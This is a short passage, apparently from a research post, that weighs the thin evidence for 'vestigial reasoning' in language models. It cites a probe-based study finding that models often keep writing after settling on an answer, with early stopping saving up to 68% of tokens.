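The evidence for vestigial reasoning is thin because it comes mainly from one model, one artificial rule and a single test with two prompts. The rule was also so simple that the model never needed written reasoning to apply it. When asked about problems too hard to solve in one step, the author guessed that a model might still write out 20 steps when it needed only a few.

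Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect when models working on other tasks had settled on their final answers. The models often kept writing after that point, depending on how difficult the task was, and stopping them early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Some of the text was therefore unnecessary, but this doesn't show that misplaced credit produced it, because the models could also have learned to write at length from the text they first trained on.
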